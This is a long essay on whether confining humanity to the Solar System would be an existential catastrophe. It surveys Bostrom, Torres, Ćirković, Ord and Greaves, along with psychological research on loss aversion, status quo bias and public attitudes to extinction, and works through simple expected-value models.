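| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | People become able to leave, but a permanent ban is already in place |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then ruins them for good | People are free to expand, but later lose the chance forever |

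The confined civilisation with 20 trillion times our present power fits best under flawed realisation, since anyone who can capture all the Sun's light is probably close to technological maturity. Bostrom calls a realisation dismal if it achieves only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have achieved, and irremediable if nobody can feasibly put it right later. A civilisation can be dismal in this sense even if its people are happy.

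That test does not depend on the present condition of the world. If historians discovered that life in 2013 was twice as good as everyone had thought, confinement would be a smaller improvement on the past, but its share of the achievable value would be the same, and so would Bostrom's verdict. The verdict could change if interstellar travel turned out to be impossible for anyone. Confinement would then waste nothing, because humanity would never have had the potential to do more.

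Bostrom accepts that calling a future a flawed realisation takes a value judgement. Someone who thinks one star is enough for most of what matters can deny that a happy future confined to one star is dismal. This reply is harder to make about permanent stagnation, because that class includes any future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. The definition uses technology as a stand-in for value, which assumes that a civilisation well short of the highest level of technology will also miss most of the value.

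### A billion good years

The strongest counterexample to that assumption comes from the philosopher Émile Torres, who then published as Phil Torres. *Is existential risk a useless category?* quotes a 2020 paper in which Torres imagines that technology advances for one more decade. Doctors learn to cure Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and heart disease, and governments get better at preventing large epidemics. Life expectancy reaches 95 around the world, the population settles at about 8 billion, and people have more opportunities to fulfil themselves than ever before. Then progress stops for good, and life continues this way for a billion years, until the brightening Sun makes Earth uninhabitable.

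About 80 quadrillion people would live under these conditions. This is very close to the future that Parfit thought a nuclear war might destroy, except that its science has stopped advancing. But Bostrom classifies it as permanent stagnation, which puts it in the same broad category as imminent human extinction.

Torres had once accepted a standard at least as demanding. *Endgame Philosophy* quotes Torres's earlier definition of an existential risk as any event that "permanently prevents us from exploiting a large portion of our cosmic endowment", which makes confinement a catastrophe almost by definition. Torres later rejected the ideal behind this definition and, posting on the forum as philosophytorres, described one of their papers as a critique of the "radical utopianism and valuation of imaginary lives" underlying the leading notion of existential risk.

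One participant in the thread agreed with Torres that the plateau is not an existential catastrophe, at least on timescales under a billion years, as long as nothing permanently prevents humanity from leaving Earth. For this commenter, a catastrophe is an event after which human welfare or moral values stay far below today's level, for example at pre-industrial levels. A plateau above today's level would be at most a disappointment. But permanently losing the ability to settle space would be a catastrophe, because it would make eventual extinction inevitable.

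On this view, stagnation is no longer catastrophic in itself, and the baseline for welfare is the status quo instead of humanity's potential. Space still matters for survival, but no longer as a source of vastly more value.

But the exception for space is hard to maintain. Torres's world stops developing in about 2030, and nobody with the technology of 2030 could settle another star. If progress has stopped for good, these people have already lost the ability to escape the ageing Sun, so the commenter ought to call the plateau a catastrophe. Settling space wouldn't prevent extinction forever either, since even the longest-lived stars burn out after trillions of years. People who find a billion good years too few because there could have been trillions are again measuring the future against its potential, though they are counting years instead of territory.

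Another comment in the thread defends the total view against Torres's charge that it treats the difference between two lesser outcomes as "negligible". The commenter writes that the difference may be negligible compared with the distance from either outcome to utopia, without being negligible in absolute terms. With Bostrom's 10²³ biological humans, a settled supercluster would produce as many years of human life in about 40 minutes as the plateau produces in a billion years. But the plateau still contains some 80 quadrillion more lives than extinction, so a totalist should strongly prefer it.

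So the counterexample is a stronger objection to the label than to the ranking. Most people who hear "existential catastrophe" think of ruins, and the term doesn't indicate whether a future contains 80 quadrillion good lives or none. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the same forum, argues that missing technological maturity matters only to people with total views of a kind that most of us reject, and that using one term for both extinction and stagnation makes the case for preventing extinction less convincing. "Only" is too strong, because Bostrom's argument applies to a range of views. But someone can care a great deal about extinction and not at all about unused galaxies.

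*Democratising Risk* proposes a more radical change. It argues that defining existential risk as a loss of value ties the whole field to one group's values, so researchers should study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of what would be lost. They could then agree that a pandemic might kill everyone without agreeing on what a galaxy is worth. Confinement would probably no longer be part of the field, because deciding whether it is a loss requires a value judgement.

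Torres eventually told readers not to care about existential risks in Bostrom's sense. In the Truthdig article *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres calls the utopian vision central to the concept a "total nonstarter" that could even be dangerous. Torres still wants to prevent human extinction.

### Whether settling space would be good

In *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018), Torres disputed the assumption made so far, that a settled universe would be worth having. Torres argued that as humanity spread, it would split into many posthuman species with their own cultures, politics and religions, and that these species would be in perpetual conflict. The argument draws on Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common power over them live in a state of war even when nobody is fighting, because none of them can feel safe. Torres thought interstellar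 civilisations would likewise "wallow in perpetual anxiety" whenever they weren't attacking their neighbours.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković argues that aggression and the defence of territory come from natural selection, and that a civilisation which has left biology behind would no longer have these drives. This answers only part of Torres's argument, which also takes from Hobbes the idea that fear leads to conflict. Two gentle civilisations might still arm themselves if neither could be sure of the other's intentions. Ćirković admits that rival goals and ideologies could also cause conflict, but says that anyone who expects them to lead to constant war has to show why.

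Ćirković is more convincing on weapons. Torres imagines some that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens or hundreds of millions of years and at least the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. The enemy would have plenty of time to prepare. But a much smaller weapon could still destroy a planet full of people, so Torres's argument can hold without the larger ones.

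Ćirković also objects that Torres treats every kind of settlement alike. Messages take minutes or hours within the Solar System and would take years or decades between neighbouring stars, which he compares to the delays that ancient empires tolerated. Societies might lose touch with each other when delays reach thousands or millions of years, but that happens only across the whole galaxy or between galaxies. If he is right, humanity could settle its nearest stars without much risk of the wars that Torres fears. But almost all of the cosmic endowment lies farther away, so on a linear view settling only those stars would recover a tiny part of what humanity would lose through confinement.

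His other main argument is about survival. He cites a traditional estimate that an asteroid impact has about a one in 100 million chance each year of causing human extinction. If nobody ever deflected an asteroid, humanity's chance of lasting a billion years on Earth would be about one in 22,000, so Torres's plateau seems to require a lot of luck. But this argument supports space technology more than interstellar settlement, because a civilisation confined to the Solar System could also deflect asteroids. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb would have a good chance of diverting one if astronomers spotted it in time.

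Torres suggests that, besides the danger of war, a settled universe would contain simulations full of agony and new planets on which wild animals suffer. Ćirković answers that Torres leaves out the happy simulations, and that wild animals will go on suffering on Earth whether or not humans leave.

The two sides need a way to compare the suffering with the happiness. Gottlieb's *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023) offers a framework for this and takes neither side. He argues that we should ask whether the expected value of the future is positive or negative, and that the stakes are astronomical either way. The answer depends on the ratio of happiness to suffering and on how much weight we give to each.

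Suppose, for simplicity, that a fraction *f* of the lives in a settled universe are miserable and the rest are happy, and that each miserable life counts *w* times as much as a happy one. Settlement then adds value only if *f* is less than 1/(1 + *w*). If misery and happiness count equally, fewer than half the lives can be miserable. If one miserable life counts as much as 99 happy ones, the limit is 1%. Population size affects how large the total is but not whether it is positive, so Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives can make settlement look enormously good or enormously bad, depending on *f* and *w*.

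Torres writes that with so many future beings, "someone somewhere would run such simulations". That is probably true, but in a large enough universe someone would do almost anything, so it implies only that *f* is above zero. We would need to know whether *f* is above the limit.

The sum hardly matters to people who hold a strict person-affecting view, which gives no weight to happy lives that never begin. Gottlieb finds that view implausible and prefers to give new happy lives at least some weight. He conservatively expects 10¹⁵ future people. If each of their lives counted for only a thousandth as much as a life today, they would still outweigh everyone now alive by more than a hundred to one.

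Someone who can't decide between Torres and Ćirković may still object to confinement because it is permanent. Bostrom argued in 2013 that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, so we should preserve our ability to find out and to steer the future accordingly. By Ord's figures, a civilisation that stayed at home for a thousand years while deciding whether to expand would lose almost nothing. Permanent confinement would remove that choice. But large-scale expansion may be just as hard to reverse, because nobody could easily call back independent settlements spread across a galaxy.

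Torres warns about the "most probable results" of settling space. If the warning is right, confinement is better than what settlement would probably bring, but it could still be far worse than the best settled future. Confinement would forfeit nothing of value only if there were also no realistic path to a good settled universe. Bostrom's definition allows for that possibility. He wrote in 2002 that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's voluntary extinction should not count as an existential disaster. By the same reasoning, staying at home would destroy none of humanity's potential if the universe were not worth settling.

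## Experiments on losses, missed gains and human extinction, 1979–2026

Torres and Ćirković disagree about what a settled universe would be like, but many people would not mind confinement either way, because humanity would not be losing anything it already has. Psychologists have studied this attitude for decades in much smaller matters, such as mugs, investments and office leases. More recently, a few have also asked the public how bad human extinction would be.

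### Gains and losses from a reference point

In traditional economic theory, people judge a choice by what they would end up with. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed in *Prospect theory* that people instead think in gains and losses, measured from a reference point, or baseline. The theory's value function describes how much each gain or loss matters to someone. It flattens as the amounts grow, so going from a gain of $100 to one of $200 matters more than going from $1,100 to $1,200. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, so losing an amount matters more than gaining the same amount, which is called loss aversion.

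The encyclopedia entry *Prospect theory* gives the example of people who would need to gain $2,000 to make up for losing $1,000. That two-to-one ratio is fairly typical. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 607 estimates, Alexander Brown and colleagues found an average just below two. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put Kahneman and Tversky's original questions to about 4,000 people in 19 countries and reported mostly the same pattern in 2020, though somewhat weaker. David Gal and Derek Rucker disputed the usual interpretation in 2018, arguing that losses don't generally weigh more than gains and that inertia could explain much of the evidence.

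The reference point can affect decisions even when lives are at stake. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 Americans. One group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group could let 400 people die for certain, or take a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, although both groups faced the same choice.

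In the first wording, the baseline is a world in which all 600 die, much like the extinction baseline for humanity. In the second, it is a world in which nobody dies, which is closer to the best-achievable baseline.

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in 2006 that people's reference point for gains and losses is what they recently expected, which can differ from what they already have. An employee who was counting on a $5,000 raise and gets $2,000 will probably be disappointed, even though she earns more than before.

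The values from the first worked example show how much this could matter for confinement. Suppose a gain matters in proportion to its square root, and a loss matters twice as much as a gain of the same size. The square root is just a simple way to make the curve flatten as gains and losses grow.

| Reference point | Confinement (worth 1,000) is | How much it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Today's world continued (1) | a gain of 999 | +32 |
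| The expected future (100,101) | a loss of 99,101 | −630 |
| Settlement of the reachable universe (1,000,000) | a loss of 999,000 | −1,999 |

The middle row simplifies Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, in which people compare an outcome with everything they thought might happen, weighted by probability. Confinement is better than both extinction and today's world, which together had an 80% chance. It still scores about −175, because the loss from missing settlement, which had a one-in-ten chance, outweighs the gains from the other two comparisons.

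Few people today expect their descendants to settle other galaxies, so most people's reference point is probably close to the first row. Someone who has spent ten years reading about the cosmic endowment may be closer to the third. If loss aversion is a mistake, it could just as easily lead that reader to exaggerate the loss as lead most people to overlook it.

### A preference for things as they are

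Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. In one question, the students imagined receiving an inheritance from a great-uncle and chose whether to invest it in shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. In the neutral version, the inheritance was a sum of money. In the other versions, the great-uncle had already invested much of it in one of the four options, and switching cost almost nothing.

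In the neutral version, 32% of the students chose municipal bonds. When the money was already in municipal bonds, 47% kept it there, and when it was in something else, only 21% switched to them. The groups were small (the 47% is 9 students out of 19), but the pattern was similar across most of the questionnaire. Pooling the answers, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if 25% of people would choose an option in a neutral choice among four, 38.5% would choose it when it was the status quo.

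Another of their questions is more like confinement. Some students imagined running a consulting firm in an older building and being able to move to a newer, more convenient one. Others imagined the firm was already in the newer building and could move to the older one. In both cases the new landlord would pay the moving costs. Measured on the same scale, students in the older building would pay an average of 10.1% more rent for the better offices, while those in the newer building wanted a rent cut of 22.4%, about twice as much, to give them up.

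The evidence for the status quo bias has held up fairly well. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, calculated that the original tests had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects as large as those reported. They repeated four of the questions with two online samples of just over 300 Americans each. They found good support for the bias in choices about safety budgets, investments and job offers, but little or none in a choice of car colour.

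Xiao and colleagues suggest that changing the colour of a car on order carries almost no cost or uncertainty, but that participants may have imagined hidden costs in the other cases. Some of what looks like bias may, if so, be ordinary caution, and settling another star is far more uncertain than changing jobs.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. It is hard to tell when such a preference is inappropriate. Their reversal test applies to anything that can vary by degree, and they illustrate it with human intelligence.

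1. Someone believes that a change in one direction would be bad overall. For example, they think that safely making everyone more intelligent would make the world worse.
2. Ask them about a change in the opposite direction. Would it be good to make everyone less intelligent?
3. If they think that would be bad too, they must believe that the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. Only a few points on a scale can be like that, so they owe us a reason why we happen to be at one of them.
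4. If they can't give a good reason, we should suspect status quo bias.

For confinement, the scale could be how much of space humanity can use. Someone who thinks expanding to a second star would be bad should consider whether losing access to half of the Solar System would be good. If not, they need to explain why one star is the right amount. But many people who would be content with confinement don't think expansion would be bad, only that missing it wouldn't be much of a loss, so this form of the test doesn't apply to them.

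We can ask them to imagine a different starting point, as in the question about offices. Suppose humanity had lived around a thousand stars for ages, and someone proposed giving up all but one. Most people would probably be appalled. If losing those stars would be so terrible, it seems odd that never getting them should hardly matter.

Much of the horror could come from the evacuation, though. Bostrom and Ord accept that transition costs can justify the status quo even when another position would be better, and they mention the United States' reluctance to adopt the metric system. Evacuating 999 star systems would be far more painful. A version without that cost would have the outer settlements shrink over thousands of years because people there choose to have fewer children. Nobody has to move, and life stays good until the last settler dies of old age. People who still think this is a terrible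 loss have a reason to regret confinement too, while those who no longer mind were probably thinking of the evacuation and can consistently be happy with one star.

Transition costs are also a reason not to settle space, since starships would be expensive. Bostrom and Ord answer the same objection to enhancing intelligence by saying that the costs come once and the benefits are permanent. That reply is at least as strong for settlement, if the benefits would last for billions of years.

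A society might also be right to keep the status quo because a change could go badly wrong. Bostrom and Ord answer that a change could also go better than expected, so uncertainty favours the status quo only when the expected losses outweigh the expected gains. If Torres is right that space settlement would bring constant war, that condition is probably met.

People with a person-affecting view can also treat the two cases differently, because only driving settlers from their homes has victims. In the case of intelligence, Bostrom and Ord reply that existing people would benefit from being smarter, or from having smarter children to support them in old age. That reply is much weaker for a settlement that begins long after those people have died.

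Attachment to what we already have is harder to dismiss as a bias. In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar and then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had, although random assignment should have given roughly half of them the gift they liked less. Bostrom and Ord admit that people may become fond of a gift once they own it, and that this need not be irrational. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small West German town that had to move to make way for a mine. Planners suggested scores of layouts, and the residents chose one extraordinarily similar to that of the old town, with its winding streets. The old layout was probably inefficient, but the residents may have loved it.

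Bostrom and Ord say that in ethics, our own attachments don't determine which outcome is better, although the feelings of everyone affected count among the consequences. People in a confined civilisation would probably love the Solar System, and settlers would love their own worlds. These attachments give each civilisation a reason to stay as it is, but they don't determine which would be better.

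Bostrom and Ord also warn in a footnote that the test tends to give less definite verdicts about very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. Going from one star to the hundred billion in the Milky Way is such a change. We could break it into about 37 doublings and ask about each, but someone with a bounded view can answer that the later ones add too little to care about.

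### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord have a second test that accounts for transition costs and risk. It starts with a poison that gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the effect. Most of us would think people should take it.

Many years later the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone more intelligent. It would be absurd to add new poison to the water to prevent this. But leaving the water alone gives people the same intelligence as if they had taken the therapy with no poison around. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for the therapy even if the water had always been clean.

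The story works because "the status quo" can mean either the current level of intelligence, which the therapy protects from the poison, or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. When the poison clears, doing nothing no longer keeps intelligence at its current level, and people who had been defending that level usually find that they don't care about it for its own sake.

We could tell a similar story about confinement, in which a dust cloud blocks half of the Sun's light and humanity settles a nearby star to replace the lost power. Thousands of years later, the cloud begins to clear. Hardly anyone would say that people should abandon the second star to return to one Sun's worth of power, which suggests that the second star would have been worth having even before the cloud came. Bostrom and Ord imagine a series of poisonings and recoveries that raises intelligence a little each time, and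 a series of dust clouds could add stars in the same way.

The story's weakness is that people are already living at the second star by the time the cloud clears, so we may be refusing to evict them without having decided that two stars are better than one.

### How the public judges extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about how most people would compare peace, near-extinction and extinction. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. They then asked other groups whether extinction would be uniquely bad, meaning much worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone.

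Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make humanity's recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. If we count only deaths, the first difference is four times the second. The researchers classified people who thought the second difference was greater as finding extinction uniquely bad.

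The samples were 1,251 members of the British public, 855 members of the American public, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause to work on. The researchers recruited these 71 people through social media groups about existential risk and a newsletter on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Each participant saw only one version of the question.

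| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| A very good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

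The percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes differently, including about a third of the Oxford students in the control version. Parfit's guess was still right about the general public. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the immediate deaths, and they used versions about zebras and sterilisation to weaken that focus. Both versions raised the British figure considerably, but the American increase for sterilisation was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

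The last row is the most relevant to baselines. The researchers told these participants that a surviving humanity would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no wars, crime or depression. The present and the number of deaths were the same as in the control version, but the share of Britons who found extinction uniquely bad was more than three times as high. People who judged a catastrophe only by how much worse it made the world than it is now would have had no reason to answer differently.

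The extra 27 percentage points among the British might reflect the quality of the future, but part of the increase could come from its greater certainty or the mention of lost culture. The text stated that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. The reminder in the row above said only that humanity could go on to a long future, so people had to guess how likely and how good that future was.

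The participants who changed their answer seem to care about a long and happy future, but the result doesn't show that they support settling the stars. The description of that future doesn't mention space, and after the smaller catastrophe humanity recovers only to "its original size", so it could have all of that without leaving Earth. To find out whether participants also care about expansion, researchers would have to offer them a choice between a happy civilization confined to the Solar System and a happy one spread across the galaxy.

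### Opinions since 2019

More recent surveys cover attitudes to extinction more broadly but don't repeat the question about three outcomes. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that between 66% and 70% of their American and Chinese samples thought extinction within a century would be bad. Most of the rest thought it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people who would die. People evidently look beyond the immediate deaths when asked to consider reasons.

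The importance people give to extinction depends on what they compare it with. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. In another, participants on average ranked extinction sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

To make the stakes clearer, Coleman and colleagues then asked half of a sample of 1,000 Americans to think first about a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered the median chance of extinction at which people said it should become the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't clearly change how they ranked extinction against other issues. A short course in expected value, which taught participants to multiply an event's probability by its consequences, didn't change their priorities either. People who are unmoved by extinction may not be much more impressed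 by calculations like Bostrom's.

### Surveys as moral evidence

The wording in the disease experiment and the promise of a good future both changed people's answers, but the two effects support different conclusions about the people who answered. Both groups in the disease experiment had the same facts. If someone prefers the certain option under one wording and the gamble under the other, the wording has swayed them, and they need to revise at least one answer, though the experiment doesn't show which.

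In the survey on extinction, the facts differed between versions. Someone who expects the real future to be mediocre could consistently say that extinction is uniquely bad when a wonderful future is certain, but not in the control version. On average, Schubert and colleagues' American participants expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse. Some of the disagreement with Parfit may therefore be about what will happen, and evidence about the future could reduce it without changing anyone's values.

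The existential-risk group have probably thought about the question for longer than anyone else in the study, but many of them may have joined the field because they already found extinction uniquely bad, which is a reason not to simply treat them as the experts. Schubert and colleagues also found that people who did better on a test of resisting quick wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and suggest that careful thought might lead more people to that view. It might, but being good at trick questions does not obviously make someone good at valuing lives, and philosophers who have thought carefully about the matter still defend person-affecting views.

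Similarly, loss aversion may explain why people mind missing out on a galaxy less than losing one, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to feel that way. That would take a separate reason to think that a loss and a missed gain of the same size matter equally, which totalists have but people with a person-affecting view don't.

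## From the best possible future to the expected future, 2015–2023

People who consider a missed gain as bad as a loss must still decide which gains humanity could have had. In 2013, Bostrom used humanity's potential as the standard, defining an event as an existential catastrophe only if it permanently and drastically destroyed that potential. Over the next ten years, philosophers tried to work out what "potential" means. Some replaced it with expected value, which takes the expected future as the baseline instead of the best achievable one.

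In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the catastrophe is the eruption. But most of the damage happened when the regime took power, which is when the catastrophe occurred on Bostrom's definition.

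They then change the story so that humanity has a slight chance of escaping, which makes it unclear whether the takeover meets Bostrom's definition. If the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out the kind of event that people want to prevent. If it is one and humanity later escapes, the loss wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential isn't all or nothing, and they define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

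Suppose the future was worth 100 in expectation before the takeover, life under the regime is worth nothing, and there is a 1% chance of an escape that would restore everything. The takeover lowers the expected value from 100 to 1. If the regime later closes off the escape, the expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count both events as existential catastrophes, although on these figures the takeover destroys 99 times as much value. The label depends on the share of the remaining value that disappears, so it doesn't measure how much was lost.

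If humanity escapes, the expected value jumps back up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one "existential hope". Their most likely past example is the origin of life. A participant in the forum thread *increasing existential hope as an effective cause* mentions a drawback of the word, which is that most people will see "catastrophe" in it.

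Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom compares humanity with its most optimistic potential, so for him failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. They find this unnatural. If life might have arisen on a planet but never did, it seems clearer to say the planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years. Humanity's failure to settle the stars could likewise be a missed eucatastrophe.

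### What Ord means by potential

Ord nevertheless returned to potential in *The Precipice* (2020), where he defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In a passage quoted in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, he says this potential includes all the possible futures still open to us, even those that depend on technology nobody has invented yet. Humanity's potential therefore includes settling other galaxies, although nobody can build a starship yet.

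But a set of futures is not an amount of value, and Ord deliberately doesn't say how the set determines our potential. Kritika Maheshwari objects to this in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, her review of the book. Some of the futures open to us are full of genocide and war, so if extinction were bad because it removes possible futures, it would be bad partly because it removes those. She suggests either counting only good futures or saying that extinction is bad because humanity loses the chance to fulfil its positive potential. Neither suggestion provides a way to compare a likely good future with a better but unlikely one.

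Ord also leaves the threshold vague, but says that an existential catastrophe must destroy most of our potential and leave very little of it. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes this and a remark that bears directly on confinement. Ord writes that if our potential is much greater than what civilisation has achieved so far, anything that merely locked in the present state would be an existential catastrophe. His example is giving up further technological progress forever. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may ruin the rest of the child's life.

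The comparison helps to explain how a catastrophe could happen without anyone noticing. But the uneducated child ends up worse off than she would have been, and she can see what other people got from school. Most inhabitants of a confined Solar System would not have existed if humanity had settled the stars, and they may know of no other civilisation to compare themselves with. Maheshwari also describes the philosopher James Lenman's doubts about treating humanity as a young person with its life ahead of it. Whether humanity is now in its childhood or its old age depends on whether it lasts another million years or dies out tomorrow.

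Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. *The Precipice* describes the last of these as civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". A happy civilisation with 20 trillion times our present power is not terrible and has a great deal of value. Ord accepts that people may want to live in a dystopia, such as a world that has permanently adopted a single fundamentalist religion or that never recognises some serious injustice, but those worlds have something wrong with them besides the missed opportunity. Happy confinement fits his general definition of existential catastrophe, at least if most of our potential lies among the stars, but doesn't fit comfortably into any of his three categories.

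### A dictatorship with an escape hatch

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves asks what "potential" would have to mean for definitions like Ord's to work. On one reading, which Ord discusses in a note, humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible.

Greaves tests this reading with the example of a global dictatorship that has advanced technology and will very probably last until humanity dies out, though people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. Because they might succeed, a wonderful future remains possible, and humanity's potential in this sense has hardly changed. Yet people who study existential risk worry about just this sort of takeover, one that almost certainly ruins the whole future. With the figures used above, the expected value falls by 99% while the value of the best possible future stays the same.

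A more fanciful problem with this reading is that perhaps no future ever becomes strictly impossible, because even if humanity died out, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle restore it atom by atom. We could count only realistic futures, but Greaves argues that a realistic future must have a high enough probability, and once probabilities matter, it is natural to use expected value.

A permanent ban on leaving the Solar System raises the same difficulty if rebels have a 1% chance of breaking it. The best possible future still includes the galaxies, so on this reading the ban has destroyed nothing.

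Ord's note also considers the value we could expect if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this reading because humanity behaves badly in many of the catastrophes people fear. If a dictatorship lasts only because its rulers refuse to step down, then under the best course of action they step down, and humanity's potential is intact. The reading has some appeal for confinement, because it distinguishes a civilisation that cannot leave home from one that could leave but doesn't. But it implies that a permanent ban on leaving is harmless as long as the rulers who enforce it could lift it.

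Greaves concludes that definitions in terms of potential, properly understood, are equivalent to definitions in terms of expected value. She thinks using expected value directly is less confusing.

### Greaves's definition

Greaves counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She measures that value from a zero at which humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. Let *V* be the expected value now, *V*(C) the expected value if event C happens, and *V*(X) the expected value if humanity goes extinct. Apart from the condition of permanence, C is an existential catastrophe if

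*V* − *V*(C) > α(*V* − *V*(X)).

The symbol α stands for the "large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable. Her test thus combines the expected-future baseline with the extinction baseline.

Greaves assumes here that extinction would be enormously bad. On some person-affecting views, or if humans do more harm to animals than good to each other, *V* − *V*(X) might be close to zero or negative. Quite small losses would then pass the test, and she accepts that people with such views would need a different benchmark.

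Defining existential catastrophe by the value actually lost, instead of by expected value, would make some odd events count as catastrophes. Suppose you help a stranger across the road, the short delay affects who is born in later generations, and a century later one of those people becomes a permanent dictator. Your help would count as an existential catastrophe because it led to an enormous loss of value. Greaves thinks we could live with that result, but it is one of her reasons for looking at expected value.

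The phrase "if C happens" can also be read in two ways. Suppose physicists publish a proof that no ship could survive the journey to another star. Expected value falls if we condition on the publication, which means treating it as information and revising our beliefs. But the publication doesn't make the journey impossible. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, in which we ask what an event would cause and don't treat it as evidence. With imaging, the proof is terrible news but not a catastrophe, whereas a ban on starships can be a catastrophe because it stops people from leaving.

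Greaves also considers what happens once everyone knows about a catastrophe. A thousand years after a ban, the expected future no longer includes many galaxies, so the ban doesn't reduce it any further. She suggests that whether something is a catastrophe may depend on the time from which we judge it. If so, the ban's enforcers could truthfully say that their own generation loses nothing from it, while historians could still say that it was a catastrophe when it began.

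### When confinement counts as a catastrophe

Greaves has a simple model of how catastrophes and eucatastrophes are related. Let S be some achievement, such as settling space. She assumes that a future with S is far better than one without it, which in turn is far better than extinction, and that the probability of S is not close to 0 or 1. Achieving S would then be a eucatastrophe, because it greatly raises expected value, and failing to achieve it would be a catastrophe, because it greatly lowers expected value. Making S more likely therefore both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

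Greaves puts no numbers into this model. The derivation below applies her definition to confinement, but it is not hers. Let extinction be worth 0, confinement 1 and settlement *R*. For now, suppose humanity will survive, with probability *p* of settling the reachable universe and 1 − *p* of staying in the Solar System.

1. The expected value is *pR* + (1 − *p*), which equals 1 + *p*(*R* − 1).
2. If an event confines humanity for good, the expected value drops to 1, so the loss is *p*(*R* − 1).
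3. As a share of the expected value, the loss is *p*(*R* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*R* − 1)).
4. That share is greater than α exactly when *p*(*R* − 1) > α/(1 − α).

The right-hand side is 1 if α is 50% and 9 if α is 90%. The results below use *R* = 1,000, as in the first worked example.

| Chance of settlement | Expected value | Share lost through confinement | Settlement multiplies expected value by |
|---|---|---|---|
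| 99% | 990 | 99.9% | 1.01 |
| 50% | 500.5 | 99.8% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 2 | about 50% | 500 |
| 0.001% | 1.01 | about 1% | 990 |

If settlement has an even chance, confinement is a catastrophe, and settlement is roughly a eucatastrophe because it would double the expected value. If settlement is almost certain, achieving it adds little to the expected value. If its chance is only one in 100,000, confinement takes away almost nothing, although settlement would be extraordinarily good luck.

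Greaves notes that failing to achieve S is no longer a catastrophe if failure was already nearly certain. How close to certain it must be depends on *R*. With *R* = 1,000 and only a 1% chance of settlement, confinement would still destroy 91% of the expected value.

The next table gives the chance of settlement above which confinement counts as a catastrophe.

| Value of settlement (*R*) | α = 50% | α = 90% |
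|---|---|---|
| 2 | never | never |
| 10 | 11% | never |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
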